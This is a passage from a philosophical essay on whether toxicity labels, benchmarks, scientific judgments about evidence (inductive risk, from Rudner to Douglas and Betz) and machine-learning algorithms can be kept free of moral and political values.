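Suppose Anna and Ben have to label this comment. They agree that it contains no slur, that its writer thinks refugees should stay out of their hosts' politics, and that some refugees would feel unwelcome on reading it. Anna labels it toxic because she thinks it demeans people to tell them that accepting shelter means giving up their say in politics. Ben doesn't, because he thinks people should be free to ask what guests owe their hosts, even when the question hurts. No further fact about the comment would settle their disagreement. Hare would say that they share a description and differ in attitude. Putnam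 might doubt that they share one, since Anna would naturally say that the writer "told refugees to know their place" and Ben that the writer "raised a fair question". They could probably write a neutral list of facts together if they had to, but they would want to put different facts first.

Real annotators often disagree. For each language they studied, Schouten and colleagues had three people label comments, just under three thousand in all, by whether each "might be (perceived as) potentially toxic, polarizing, or otherwise negative" towards someone. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It ranged from 0.32 for German and Dutch to 0.60 for Turkish and averaged 0.42. If half of all labels were "toxic", two annotators would agree on 50% of comments by chance, and a kappa of 0.42 would mean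 they agreed on 71%.

Some of this could be carelessness, so the team went back over 47 English comments in which all the annotators had seen a toxic implication but could differ over whom it was about or what it alleged. Depending on the question, they had given identical answers on 34% to 82% of the comments. After they corrected errors and counted answers that could both be right as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining differences came from readings that each annotator accepted as valid, which is evidence against dismissing disagreement as noise. But the sample left out every comment on which annotators had disagreed about toxicity itself, so it can't show how many of those disputes were like Anna and Ben's.

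Earlier research reviewed in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of slurs reclaimed by the groups they target, found that labels also varied with annotators' demographics, experiences and beliefs. If a developer settles disagreements among annotators by majority vote, the model learns to predict what most of these annotators would call toxic. Its output is then rather like one of Millgram's starred words. "Toxic\*" describes how certain people would react, but a website that deletes whatever the model flags is again treating the word as a condemnation.

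In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to keep description and evaluation apart. Their annotators watched short first-person videos and wrote down facts, then reasons based on those facts, then reasonable next actions. They had to keep words such as "rude" and "irresponsible" out of the facts when they could give the same information by describing something visible. Two annotators worked independently on each of 20 clips, and their agreement was 0.82 on the facts, 0.91 on the reasons and 0.61 on the action chosen. This supports Hare, since people could describe a social situation without thick words and mostly agree. However, annotators had to list "normatively salient" facts, so they already needed a sense of what mattered to decide which facts to include. The lower figure for actions is weak evidence of a clash of values, because two people can pick different actions and consider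 both reasonable.

### Intelligence as a score

People use "intelligent" both to praise someone and to describe what they can do. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) use this dual role to compare IQ tests with machine-learning benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Some psychologists have tried to avoid the evaluative side by studying only Spearman's *g*, a statistical factor that represents what performance on different mental tasks has in common. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that someone still has to choose the tasks, and that *g* may vary with the choice. Researchers also defend IQ tests by showing that scores predict education, jobs and health, which they look at because people value them.

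Benchmark designers face the same choices. SuperGLUE, an older test of English "general-purpose language understanding", averaged the scores on eight tasks. On a benchmark with only two tasks, model A might score 90 for arithmetic and 60 for summarising, while model B scores 70 and 76. With equal weights, A wins by 75 to 73. If summarising counts double, B wins by 74 to 70. The designer can't determine which weights to use by measuring the models. The choice can also reinforce itself, because developers work on the kinds of model that do well on popular benchmarks, and other kinds fall further behind.

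Some of this would not have changed Weber's mind, since he already accepted that scientists choose their topics by what they find important. A report that model A scored 90 on these arithmetic problems is a plain description. But calling the average "intelligence" or "understanding" adds an evaluation, because the name implies to buyers and funders that the model with the higher number is better. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li keep a limited form of neutrality. They think that once people have used their values to choose the tasks and the standards of validity, only considerations that bear on truth should decide the results.

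### Definition by stipulation

Defining the label could get Anna and Ben to apply it the same way, but they would still argue over what the definition should be. Suppose a company declared that a comment is toxic if and only if it contains a word from a published list. Anna and Ben would then both mark the comment about the parade as not toxic, and a simple program could do it for them. But Anna would object that the list leaves out what she was worried about.

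More careful definitions also contain judgments. Schouten and colleagues break a toxic comment into parts, including whom it is about, what it alleges, and what the writer and the experts believe. Under their scheme, a comment that credits a group with some superior quality counts as toxic only if experts would disbelieve it, so truth is a defence. A moderator who thinks people can use a true statistic to humiliate others would write a different rule. Annotators also agreed no more about the parts than about whether a comment was toxic overall. Among comments in which every annotator saw a toxic implication, average kappa was 0.24 for the type of allegation and 0.14 for whether it was negative, positive or neutral. These figures exaggerate the disagreement, because annotators sometimes had different implications in mind, and because kappa tends to be low when nearly all the answers are the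 same, as they were here, with most being "negative".

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether people apply a given rule the same way they report the facts it mentions. They invented four rules, such as one for dogs in an apartment building, each prohibiting three features, and collected 2,000 images or comments for each rule. Twenty people per item said only which features were present, such as whether a dog was large, and the researchers used their answers to work out whether the item broke the rule. Another twenty saw the rule and said whether the item broke it.

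The two groups' results differed, which suggests that judging a violation involves more than finding the facts and applying the rule. Those who saw the rule found fewer violations, by 15 to 20 percentage points on average for dogs and school meals and by less than 8 for clothes and online comments. They were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 features. Telling the first group what the question was for, without giving them the rule, didn't remove the gap. Models trained on the first group's labels found more violations than human judges did.

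Putnam could take this as support, since people seem to apply even "large" differently when a penalty depends on it. Hare could answer that "large" is merely vague, and that people set the threshold differently for different purposes. On his view, the landlord should replace "large" with "over 25 kilograms", so that anyone with scales would get the same result whether or not they had read the rule. The landlord would still have to choose the number, but tenants could see it, and the owner of a calm old Labrador weighing 26 kilograms would know to dispute the threshold.

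## Can science be free of values?

The value-free ideal would keep moral and political values out of scientists' judgments about whether they have enough evidence for a result. The main objection is that scientists can't work out from the evidence alone how much is enough, for example to call a drug safe, just as a landlord can't work out by weighing dogs that his limit should be 25 kilograms. Many philosophers think scientists face this problem whenever they announce a result.

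### What the ideal permits

The ideal of value-free science applies to only part of the research process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* follows Weber in separating four stages at which values may affect research: choosing a problem, gathering evidence, accepting a hypothesis, and applying the result. Hardly anyone objects to values at the first and last stages. A charity may pay for research on strokes because strokes ruin lives, and a health service may refuse to buy the resulting drug because it costs too much. Values may also limit methods. An ethics committee can forbid a trial that would leave sick people untreated, even if it would give the clearest answer.

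Defenders of the value-free ideal object only when *non-epistemic* values, meaning moral, social, political or practical ones, affect the judgment of whether the evidence supports a claim. In that judgment they allow only *epistemic* values, such as accuracy, consistency and simplicity, which they think help scientists reach the truth. They have in mind cases like Nazi Germany, where supporters of a "German physics" condemned relativity because its inventors were Jewish, and the Soviet Union, where the biologist Nikolai Vavilov died in prison because his genetics didn't fit the official ideology. Tobacco and drug companies have more often bent the usual standards of research to get the result they wanted.

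Scientists' failure to live up to the ideal of value-free science is not an argument against it. Matthew Brown rejects the ideal in *For Values in Science*, but he accepts that people can sensibly strive for something they will never fully achieve. He thinks a critic of the ideal has to show that scientists *ought* to consult non-epistemic values when they judge evidence, even if they could avoid doing so.

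### Rudner's threshold

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, considered the usual criticisms of the ideal of value-free science too weak. Critics had pointed out that people do science because they value it, choose which problems to study, and bring their prejudices into the laboratory. Rudner thought defenders could answer these points because the choices to do science and to study a particular problem come before the scientific work starts, and prejudices are faults that a good scientist tries to correct.

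Rudner argued that scientific work itself requires value judgments. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. He held that this depends on how serious a mistake would be, "in the typically ethical sense". We would want to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of some poison than that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is sound. Philosophers now call the chance of such an error, together with the harm it would do, *inductive risk*.

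Rudner gave no formula, but one follows if we assume that people should choose whichever option has the lower expected cost. Let *p* be the probability of the hypothesis on the evidence, C₁ the cost of accepting it if it is false, and C₂ the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Correct decisions cost nothing. Accepting is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)C₁. The expected cost of rejecting is *p*C₂. Accepting is therefore better when

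(1 − *p*)C₁ < *p*C₂.

Adding *p*C₁ to both sides gives C₁ < *p*(C₁ + C₂), and so

*p* > C₁/(C₁ + C₂).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, one should accept the hypothesis when its probability exceeds 0.5. If wrongly accepting it is 99 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the threshold is 0.99. An inspector who is 95% sure that a batch of buckles is sound should therefore ship it, if shipping a bad buckle is about as bad as wasting a good one. With the same confidence in a batch of a drug, the inspector should hold it back if shipping a bad batch is 99 times as bad as discarding a good one. The threshold depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other, which no test of the drug can measure.

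Rudner saw the same choice in statistics. He quotes a textbook that lists three customary significance levels, 5%, 1% and 0.3%, and says there is "nothing sacred" about them. A result is significant at the 5% level if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than one time in twenty. This level differs from *p*, which also depends on how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand. But choosing a stricter level still makes false positives rarer and, with the same amount of data, false negatives more common.

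### Reporting the probability and stopping there

Richard Jeffrey replied that accepting hypotheses isn't a scientist's job. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he imagines that someone has tested a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. Suppose the batch is safe with probability 0.97, and the doctor requires at least 0.99 but the vet only 0.9. A scientist who simply accepts or rejects the claim that the batch is safe can't meet both standards. Applying the strictest threshold to everyone doesn't help, because the vet then throws away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. The difficulty is worse for a law of physics, which people will use for purposes nobody has thought of yet. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report the probability and let the doctor and the vet make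 their own decisions. People who build risk scores now often defend them with the same argument.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who settles on 0.97 accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 0.97, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. He was partly right. Someone who will bet at four to one that the ice on a lake is thick enough to skate on has a degree of belief, but she needn't accept a hypothesis about what that degree is. A published probability is different, because other people will rely on it and may be harmed if it is wrong. Jeffrey admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It needed a satisfactory theory of probability, and it didn't resemble science as we know it, since physics books state Maxwell's equations without giving them a probability.

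In simple cases the regress is less of a problem than Rudner suggested. If a scientist thinks it equally likely that the right figure is 0.9 or 0.7, she can report the average, 0.8, without considering the consequences of a mistake. Avoiding such considerations is harder when she must choose among models to get any figure. The philosopher Eric Winsberg argues that social values unavoidably influence the probabilities climate scientists get from their models. Wendy Parker objects that he exaggerates this influence, although she doesn't think her objections wholly refute him. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right about Rudner's argument but defends a stronger version of it for scientists who advise governments.

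Jeffrey's version of the value-free ideal withstands Rudner's argument best as a rule about belief. A scientist can believe something to degree 0.97 without caring who will use the vaccine, but it is less clear that she can publish that figure without caring.

### Levi's professional standards

Isaac Levi thought Rudner and Jeffrey were both wrong. In a 1960 paper, reprinted as *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1984), he argued that scientists do accept hypotheses and can do so without relying on their own preferences. Audi (1982), in *Philosophy Of Science On The Moral Neutrality Of Scientific Acceptance*, sets out Levi's reasons and mostly agrees with them. One is that accepting a hypothesis differs from acting on it. A chemist may accept that a drug isn't toxic and still refuse to support its general use, because she thinks the evidence only just justifies her belief. The other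 is that scientists commit themselves to their profession's rules of inference and then need no further value judgments to apply them.

A puzzle that Audi mentions supports the first point. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing. Someone who believes everything at least that probable will believe that each ticket will lose, and also that one will win. Actions don't raise this problem, since a person can sensibly decline all 1,000 tickets, one at a time, while knowing that one will win. Rudner's threshold therefore makes more sense as a rule for acting than as a rule for believing.

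Scientists still need a basis for choosing their rules of inference. One could use purely epistemic considerations in the formula, with C₁ as the badness of believing something false and C₂ as the badness of missing a truth. If the first is 19 times as bad as the second, the threshold is 0.95. But that ratio needs a justification, and Brown, following the philosopher Torsten Wilholt, argues that wanting the truth doesn't settle how to weigh these two errors against each other.

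Levi's side can point out that professions often have strict standards even when no lives are at stake. Particle physicists, for example, usually announce a new particle only if chance alone would produce such a strong signal less than once in about 3.5 million times. They search through so much data that a looser standard would keep leading them to mistake flukes for discoveries. Levi's ideal holds where a profession can defend its standard on such epistemic grounds. In drug regulation, officials set standards with patients in mind, so a statistician can apply those standards without making a moral judgment only because the officials have already made it.

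### Doubtful slides

Jeffrey and Levi both ask what scientists should do once they have the evidence. Heather Douglas argues that inductive risk arises earlier. Her *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* describes a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. The researchers gave three groups of rats different doses, kept a fourth group for comparison, and examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours after two years. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups of experts re-examined the slides and came to different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. An industry-sponsored re-examination made dioxin look less dangerous, and its results helped to weaken Maine's water-quality standards.

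To simplify, suppose there are 50 rats, of which 10 clearly have tumours, 30 clearly don't, and 10 are doubtful. A pathologist who counts the doubtful slides as tumours reports a cancer rate of 40%, and one who doesn't reports 20%. A statistician can then follow Jeffrey's advice exactly, but the probability she reports will depend on how the pathologist classified those ten slides. Counting too many slides as tumours may subject factories to expensive and pointless rules, while counting too few may lead to people drinking polluted water. People who label examples for a learning algorithm have to make similar choices.

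A scientist could report "between 20% and 40%" and pass the uncertainty on. Douglas replies that scientists often can't say how large the uncertainty is. For example, epidemiologists take causes of death from death certificates, which are unreliable for soft-tissue sarcoma, a rare cancer, and nobody knows quite how unreliable. Where scientists can estimate the uncertainty, Douglas repeats Rudner's point that the estimate may be wrong too.

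Douglas also makes a moral argument that Rudner does not. We expect everyone to consider the harm their mistakes could foreseeably do, and we prosecute drivers who don't. Scientists could claim an exemption if truth mattered more than anything else, but we already forbid some experiments on people, however informative they would be. Scientists could also claim one if someone else considered the possible harms for them. But choices like the pathologist's come up throughout a study, so that person would have to monitor the work continually, and Douglas thinks the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits.

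Norton (2021), in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, thinks the argument, at least in Rudner's form, relies on two senses of "scientist". In a narrow sense, a scientist only reports how the evidence bears on a hypothesis. When she advises a drug manufacturer, she also acts as a member of society and makes moral judgments. Norton adds that most scientific hypotheses have no such consequences, and asks whether Niels Bohr should have raised his standards in 1913 because his model of the atom would one day help people build bombs. Douglas can agree about Bohr, since she holds scientists responsible only for harm they could foresee. Norton's distinction is also difficult to apply to the pathologist, because a scientist in the narrow sense has no cancer rate to report until the pathologist has classified the slides.

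### Direct and indirect roles

In a 2009 book, Douglas distinguished two roles that values can play in decisions. In a *direct* role, a value is itself a reason for the choice, as when someone studies dioxin because she wants to protect the people who live near a factory. In an *indirect* role, a value only helps determine how much evidence is enough. Douglas accepts direct roles in choosing topics and limiting methods, but not in deciding what the evidence shows, so a pathologist's politics should not be a reason for her findings.

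If a pathologist who favours strict regulation records a plainly healthy liver as cancerous to help her cause, she is using a value in place of evidence. Douglas condemns this as firmly as any defender of the value-free ideal would. But if a slide is doubtful, and she counts it as a tumour because missing one would be worse than a false alarm, the value has an indirect role. If a better test later shows that the liver is healthy, she no longer has a reason to count it as a tumour, even though she still wants strict regulation. Douglas says that Hume's prohibition still holds, since values don't describe the world as evidence does.

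Even if her argument is right, nobody may treat a value as evidence. This rule excludes the reasoning of the Nazi physicists and of the sponsored researcher who starts from the desired conclusion. It is hard to enforce, though, because a dishonest pathologist and a cautious one may record the same ambiguous slide in the same way, and the pathologists themselves may not be sure whether they are being dishonest or cautious.

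### Does inductive risk make science less objective?

Rudner thought his conclusion called for a "radical reworking" of scientific objectivity. Brown cites several philosophers who see no threat to objectivity. One of them, Paul Hoyningen-Huene, argues that inductive risk leaves it intact. He calls a report objective if the reporter adds nothing that distorts what it describes. Keeping values out may help prevent distortion, but it isn't what "objective" means, so one has to look at what each value does in each case.

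His example is the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, which Rudner had also wondered about. Some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to a history that Hoyningen-Huene quotes, none of them put the chance higher than about one in three million. That would have been an acceptable risk almost anywhere else, but with some 2.3 billion people alive, it meant an expected loss of nearly 800 lives. The physicists had good moral reasons to demand stronger evidence than usual, and doing so made them more careful without distorting their calculations.

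Hoyningen-Huene also claims that values can only raise the standard of evidence in this way, never lower it. Doctors may give a desperate patient an untested drug, he says, but scientists won't declare that it works just because they would hate to miss a cure. This is plausible as long as the scientists can put off a verdict. The pathologist often can't, so if she demands more evidence before recording a tumour, she is accepting less before recording a healthy liver. His main point doesn't depend on this claim, because the seriousness of a mistake can move the threshold without changing how probable anything is. If the pathologist reports the threshold she used, readers with different values can at least see what they would need to recheck.

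### Hedging until nobody could reasonably object

Gregor Betz has proposed another way to save the value-free ideal. Scientists can weaken a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt, and then assert the weaker claim. Instead of saying that the sea will rise by 60 centimetres, they might say that it will rise by between 30 centimetres and a metre, or only that they can't rule out a rise of more than a metre. Unlike Jeffrey, Betz doesn't require scientists to give a probability. His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research and grades the uncertainty of its findings.

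The threshold formula shows why this strategy is attractive. A claim with a probability of 0.9999 passes the threshold of anyone who thinks wrongly accepting it is less than 9,999 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, so people with very different values can accept it. The strategy still has limits, because the physicists in 1945 could reasonably worry about a chance of one in three million.

*The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues against Betz that the IPCC still has to "translate" claims and that the original objection applies to its work. Brown objects that hedged claims can be useless. A town planning a sea wall can do little with an estimate of "between zero and five metres". Scientists must decide how much certainty to give up to say something helpful, and that depends partly on what the town needs.

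Brown is right that no general rule could settle how far scientists should hedge. But a defender of the value-free ideal can reply that it always allowed values to guide the choice of question, and "Will the rise be under a metre?" is a different question from "Will it be under five?" Scientists can answer both and state their confidence in each, and the town's needs don't affect how well the evidence supports either answer. Betz's version of the ideal therefore holds up fairly well for the last step of an inquiry, when scientists phrase their conclusions. It doesn't help with the doubtful slides unless everyone who handled the data hedged too.

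### Brown's replies to other defenders

Some defenders of value-free science argue that voters don't elect scientists, so scientists' values shouldn't shape laws that everyone has to obey. The sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, on one reading that Brown discusses, also feared that the public would stop trusting scientists who aimed at anything besides truth. Brown takes the democratic worry seriously, but he thinks it bears on which values scientists should use, which might be the majority's or those that any democracy depends on. He also doubts that the public loses trust in scientists who have values, and cites a study by Hicks and Lobato.

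Sheykh Rezaee and Bikaraan-Behesht (2023), in *Value-Free Ideal Is an Epistemic Ideal*, accept that scientists sometimes ought to weigh moral consequences, but deny that this refutes the ideal of value-free science. They draw on Susan Wolf's argument that nobody should want to be a moral saint, since a saint would have no time for music or cooking. Even if Wolf is right that sainthood is a poor plan for a whole life, it can still be a *moral* ideal. Similarly, freedom from values can remain an ideal for the pursuit of truth even when other duties override it. Brown replies that scientists have both epistemic and moral duties, and need an ideal that tells them what to do all things considered. His reply doesn't refute their argument, which treats the value-free ideal as only one consideration among several.

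Menon and Stegenga, whose defence Brown considers one of the best, say that scientists should typically act *as if* science should be value-free, by reducing the number of points at which people with different values would draw different conclusions. Stamenkovic (2023), in *Straightening the 'Value-Laden Turn'*, likewise wants scientists to minimise the influence of outside values rather than exclude it. For example, a laboratory can hide from its pathologists which rats received dioxin. The pathologists still have to decide how to classify doubtful slides, but they can't apply a different standard to the treated rats.

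Brown objects that scientists need values to judge when such precautions are worth the trouble, and he counts every middle position as a rejection of the ideal. This is partly a dispute about definitions, since Brown defines the ideal as all or nothing, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as striving to *minimise* the influence of non-epistemic values. Inductive risk is a strong objection to the absolute version but a much weaker one to the milder version, under which a laboratory hides the labels and then admits that some judgment remains.

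### Who decides which values are epistemic?

All these versions assume that we can tell epistemic values from other values. Helen Longino argues that the list of epistemic values is itself open to political dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that relying on traditional values such as simplicity, consistency and breadth of scope can bring social and political values into scientific judgments. Her feminist alternatives include novelty, "ontological heterogeneity" (roughly, a readiness to recognise many different kinds of thing), applicability to human needs, and the diffusion of power.

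Suppose doctors have one standard list of heart attack symptoms, based mainly on studies of men. The traditional scientific values of simplicity and consistency favour keeping it, because a theory with one list is simpler than a theory with separate lists for men and women, and it fits better with what doctors already accept. But if women's symptoms often differ, choosing the theory for these reasons will harm women, because doctors will be more likely to miss their heart attacks.

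Norton prefers to call these standards "criteria" rather than "values", because people seek them as means to truth and can't choose which ones work. An inconsistent theory, for example, contains at least one falsehood regardless of anyone's politics. He thinks simplicity is useful only when it stands in for background facts about a particular subject. Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's because it traced many apparent movements of the planets to one cause, the motion of the Earth. On this view, doctors should prefer a single list of symptoms for both sexes only if they have reason to think that men and women have the same symptoms. They can find out by studying women, and although feminism may prompt that study, the answer depends on the patients' symptoms.

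This is a good answer to the claim that the whole list is political, but it also partly supports Longino, because it means scientists can't cite simplicity as a reason without saying why it should work in the case at hand. Brown raises a further difficulty. Under Daniel Steel's influential definition, a value is epistemic if it promotes the discovery of truth in a given context. Feminist values would then count as epistemic wherever they help researchers uncover a bias, and researchers might not know whether they help until they had tried working with them.

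The value-free ideal survives Longino's criticism, but with a shorter list of approved standards. Accuracy and consistency stay on the list, and simplicity stays where scientists can say why it should work. Some of her alternatives might qualify on the same terms. Readiness to recognise different kinds of patient would qualify for any disease that takes several forms. Applicability to human needs would not qualify, because a theory about heart attacks is no more likely to be true because patients need it, even though their need is an excellent reason to study the subject.

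## Are learning algorithms free of values?

A pathologist classifying doubtful slides may be tired or hope for a particular result. A learning algorithm can't get tired or hope, so one might expect it to come closer to the value-free ideal. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 40% of respondents thought computer programs can make decisions without human bias.

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024), Johnson starts from this survey and asks what the 40% could mean. Human values do affect a program's output, because data record a society's injustices. If doctors have often missed heart attacks in women, for example, their records will understate how many women have them. So the 40% may mean only that engineers can work with such data without adding value judgments of their own. Real engineers often fail at this, for instance because their employers want a profit, but that could be mere human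 weakness. Johnson therefore asks whether even an ideal engineer, free of self-interest and outside pressure, could build a value-free algorithm. She thinks not, at least when the algorithm works on real data and its results affect people.

### The gap between data and conclusions

Johnson's argument begins with the fact that data are always consistent with more than one conclusion. If a program receives the numbers 2, 4 and 8, the next could be 16 (each number is double the last) or 14 (the *n*th number is *n*² − *n* + 2). A fourth number would eliminate at least one of these rules, but infinitely many others would still fit. Johnson connects this with another of Hume's arguments, the problem of induction. Past cases support a prediction only if the future resembles the past, and anyone who defends this assumption by pointing to its past success is already relying on it. The assumption is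 also too vague to decide between 16 and 14, since both continue a pattern in the earlier numbers.

Every learning algorithm therefore needs further assumptions, which Johnson calls canons of inference. Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, makes a similar point against the view that machine learning lets scientists do without theory. Neither point concerns morals or politics, so a defender of the value-free ideal can accept both and still say that engineers should choose their assumptions by epistemic values alone. Johnson denies that this would keep other values out, and gives two arguments adapted from Longino's criticism of the traditional list of epistemic values.

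Johnson's *justification argument* concerns the reasons for preferring one standard to another. Longino considers the choice between novelty and consistency with accepted theories. Someone who thinks accepted theories have helped to hide the oppression of women has a political reason to prefer novelty, while someone content with the way things are has a political reason to prefer consistency. An engineer may have to choose between a parametric model, such as a straight line relating blood pressure to the risk of a stroke, and a non-parametric one, whose shape can become more complicated as data come in. She might choose the line because it is simpler, but if asked why simplicity matters here, Johnson expects her to mention what the program is for and where people will use it. Those facts are partly social, so on this view the original choice was value-laden too.

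The *constitutive argument* applies even to an engineer who cares only about epistemic standards. Johnson's example is Ambien, a sleeping drug that American regulators approved in 1992 at the same dose for men and women. The trials had ignored average differences in how the two sexes metabolise it. Twenty years later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should, leaving many women with enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. Johnson blames a preference for simplicity. The researchers assumed one kind of body, and in a society that treats men as the normal case, that body was male. In a society that treated women as the normal case, the same assumption would have favoured women, and a balanced sample would express an egalitarian value. She concludes that simplicity always brings in some social value, though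 which one depends on the society.

As with the list of heart attack symptoms, a researcher who wanted only accuracy for everyone who would take the drug had reason enough to study women. But a researcher who wanted the dose to be right for as many trial participants as possible could have called the male dose accurate, because most participants were men. Researchers therefore have to decide which people a dose must be right for before they can call it accurate.

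The same problem arises with the *loss function*, the penalty formula in the training objective. Johnson says it should approximate the real loss from a wrong prediction, and people can lose in many ways. Suppose three similar patients stay in hospital for 1, 2 and 12 days, and a model must make one forecast for patients like them. If the penalty is the square of the error, the best forecast is the mean, 5 days. If the penalty is the size of the error, the best forecast is the median, 2 days. The three records can't determine which formula to use. A kitchen ordering meals for all three patients needs the mean, because it gives the right total, while a patient who wonders when she is likely to go home may prefer the median.

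### Could a program just update probabilities?

One reply to Johnson, following Jeffrey's defence of the value-free ideal, is that the program should report probabilities and leave decisions to others. Critics of Jeffrey say that real scientists don't have precise probabilities that they revise by a fixed rule, so they end up accepting hypotheses. But a computer might come much closer to doing what Jeffrey described. Johnson therefore grants, for the sake of argument, that merely updating probabilities on fixed evidence could be free of values.

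She thinks this saves very little of the ideal, because most programs in use go on to classify things, as when a website's filter deletes a comment, and a strict defender would have to give those programs up. That is true, but it concerns what people do with an inference, and a hospital could still run a program that only reports probabilities. Her more important answer is that somebody designed the method that produces the probabilities, and the justification and constitutive arguments apply to that design.

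### General rules and local assumptions

Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning* (December 2025), agrees that value-laden choices are inevitable in designing learning algorithms, but doesn't think Johnson's argument shows it. Machine learning textbooks contain many seemingly epistemic reasons for preferring one algorithm to another, and he wants an account that has room for them.

Sterkenburg first separates the learning algorithm from the trained model. Inductive risk clearly arises for the trained model, because whether it is good enough to use depends on the harm its mistakes would do. But Johnson wanted to examine "inference itself", and the best candidate for that is the learning algorithm, which derives a general rule from examples. Sterkenburg treats the loss function, at least to begin with, as part of stating the problem. On that view, choosing between the mean and the median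 stay is a choice about which question to ask, made before inference starts.

Next he divides the learning algorithm itself into a general rule, which works for any subject, and assumptions about the subject at hand. One such rule is Bayes's rule. After seeing evidence *E*, the new probability of a hypothesis *H* should be

*p*(*H* | *E*) = *p*(*E* | *H*) *p*(*H*) / *p*(*E*).

The same rule applies to crystals and to strokes, but using it requires a *prior*, the probabilities one starts with. Suppose a chemist is 95% sure that every crystalline substance has a single characteristic form. After seeing one crystal of a new salt, she can be about 95% sure that all samples of the salt have that form, provided that seeing the crystal doesn't change her confidence in the principle. Someone who expects forms to vary from sample to sample would apply the same rule and learn much less from the same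 crystal.

Another general rule is *empirical risk minimisation*: from a given class of candidate models, pick the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. Here the choice of class contains the assumptions. Mathematicians have proved guarantees for this rule, and the simplest is for a finite class of *N* candidates. If the examples are independent draws from one unchanging source, then

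*n* ≥ ln(2*N*/δ) / (2ε²)

examples are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every candidate's error rate on the sample is within ε of its true error rate. The winner's true rate is then at most 2ε above that of the best candidate. With 1,000 candidates, and 0.05 for both ε and δ, about 2,120 examples will do. With a million candidates it takes about 3,500. The guarantee holds whether the examples are tumours or handwriting, but the best candidate in the class may still be terrible.

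Sterkenburg also asks what it means for a value to be involved in a choice, and borrows an answer from the philosopher Z. B. Ward. Values may merely help cause a choice or be affected by it. In that sense nearly everything in machine learning is value-laden, since people start projects because they want something and the results have consequences. A more interesting question is whether values supply *reasons* for a choice. If a politician who owns nursing homes votes for better care for the elderly because he will make money from it, the money is his motivating reason. The justifying reason, which he may give in his speech, is that old people need the care.

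Sterkenburg uses these distinctions to identify both motivating and justifying epistemic reasons. The chemist's motivating reason for her assumption about crystals is that she thinks it is true. The guarantee above gives a justifying reason for empirical risk minimisation. Bayesians offer several justifications of their own, including one about betting. Someone who is 60% sure of rain and also 60% sure of no rain would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains and another 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't, and would lose 20 cents whatever the weather. Critics object that avoiding such losses is a practical aim rather than an epistemic one, so this justification may not be purely epistemic.

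### Why the inference is too quick

Johnson argues that general standards fill the gap between data and conclusions, and that social values lie behind those standards. Sterkenburg objects that general standards needn't fill the gap. The chemist fills it with a belief about crystals, which is neither a value nor a standard like simplicity, so an argument about how to choose standards doesn't obviously apply to that belief.

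One could keep asking what justifies the chemist's belief, and then what justifies that, until no evidence is left. But if Hume's sceptical argument shows that nothing can ultimately justify induction, then moral and political values can't justify it either. Johnson suggests that people have to stop justifying somewhere and that where they stop is a practical decision. Sterkenburg finds this suggestion natural, but it presupposes that engineers must make such a decision. Theorists worked out the general rules in order to learn accurately, and an engineer in any social setting can rely on the theorists' reasons.

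His criticism is convincing against the claim that the gap *by itself* brings in social values. It would be less convincing if engineers usually had a well-supported belief to fill the gap with. Often they have none and try several designs to see which works.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Dotan (2020) argues in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning* that values are needed whatever the subject or social setting. She relies on the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert proved for learning algorithms in 1996. According to the theorem, all learning algorithms perform equally well on cases they haven't seen, when performance is averaged over all possible situations.

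For example, suppose a program has learned from some patients and must now predict "stroke" or "no stroke" for three new ones. There are eight possible sets of outcomes. If the program predicts three strokes, it gets all three right in one set, two right in three sets, one right in three sets and none right in one set, which averages 1.5. Any other set of predictions also averages 1.5, so a careful statistical method does no better on this average than tossing a coin.

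In an earlier talk, *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, Dotan argued that if all methods are equally accurate on average, simplicity is no better a guide to the truth than random guessing. She concludes that accuracy can't determine which theory to prefer, nor can other epistemic values without independent justification, and that the natural way to choose is by non-epistemic values. She hopes this answers people who think that values influence science only when scientists make mistakes, or only in politically sensitive fields.

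The weak point is that the average gives all eight sets of outcomes the same weight. This amounts to assuming that a fair coin decides whether each new patient has a stroke, so nobody could learn anything about new patients from earlier ones. Sterkenburg points out that this version of the theorem assumes the world is unlearnable. Another version, which needs no average, shows only that for every learning algorithm there is some situation in which it is likely to do badly. Engineers therefore need assumptions, but this version leaves open what kind.

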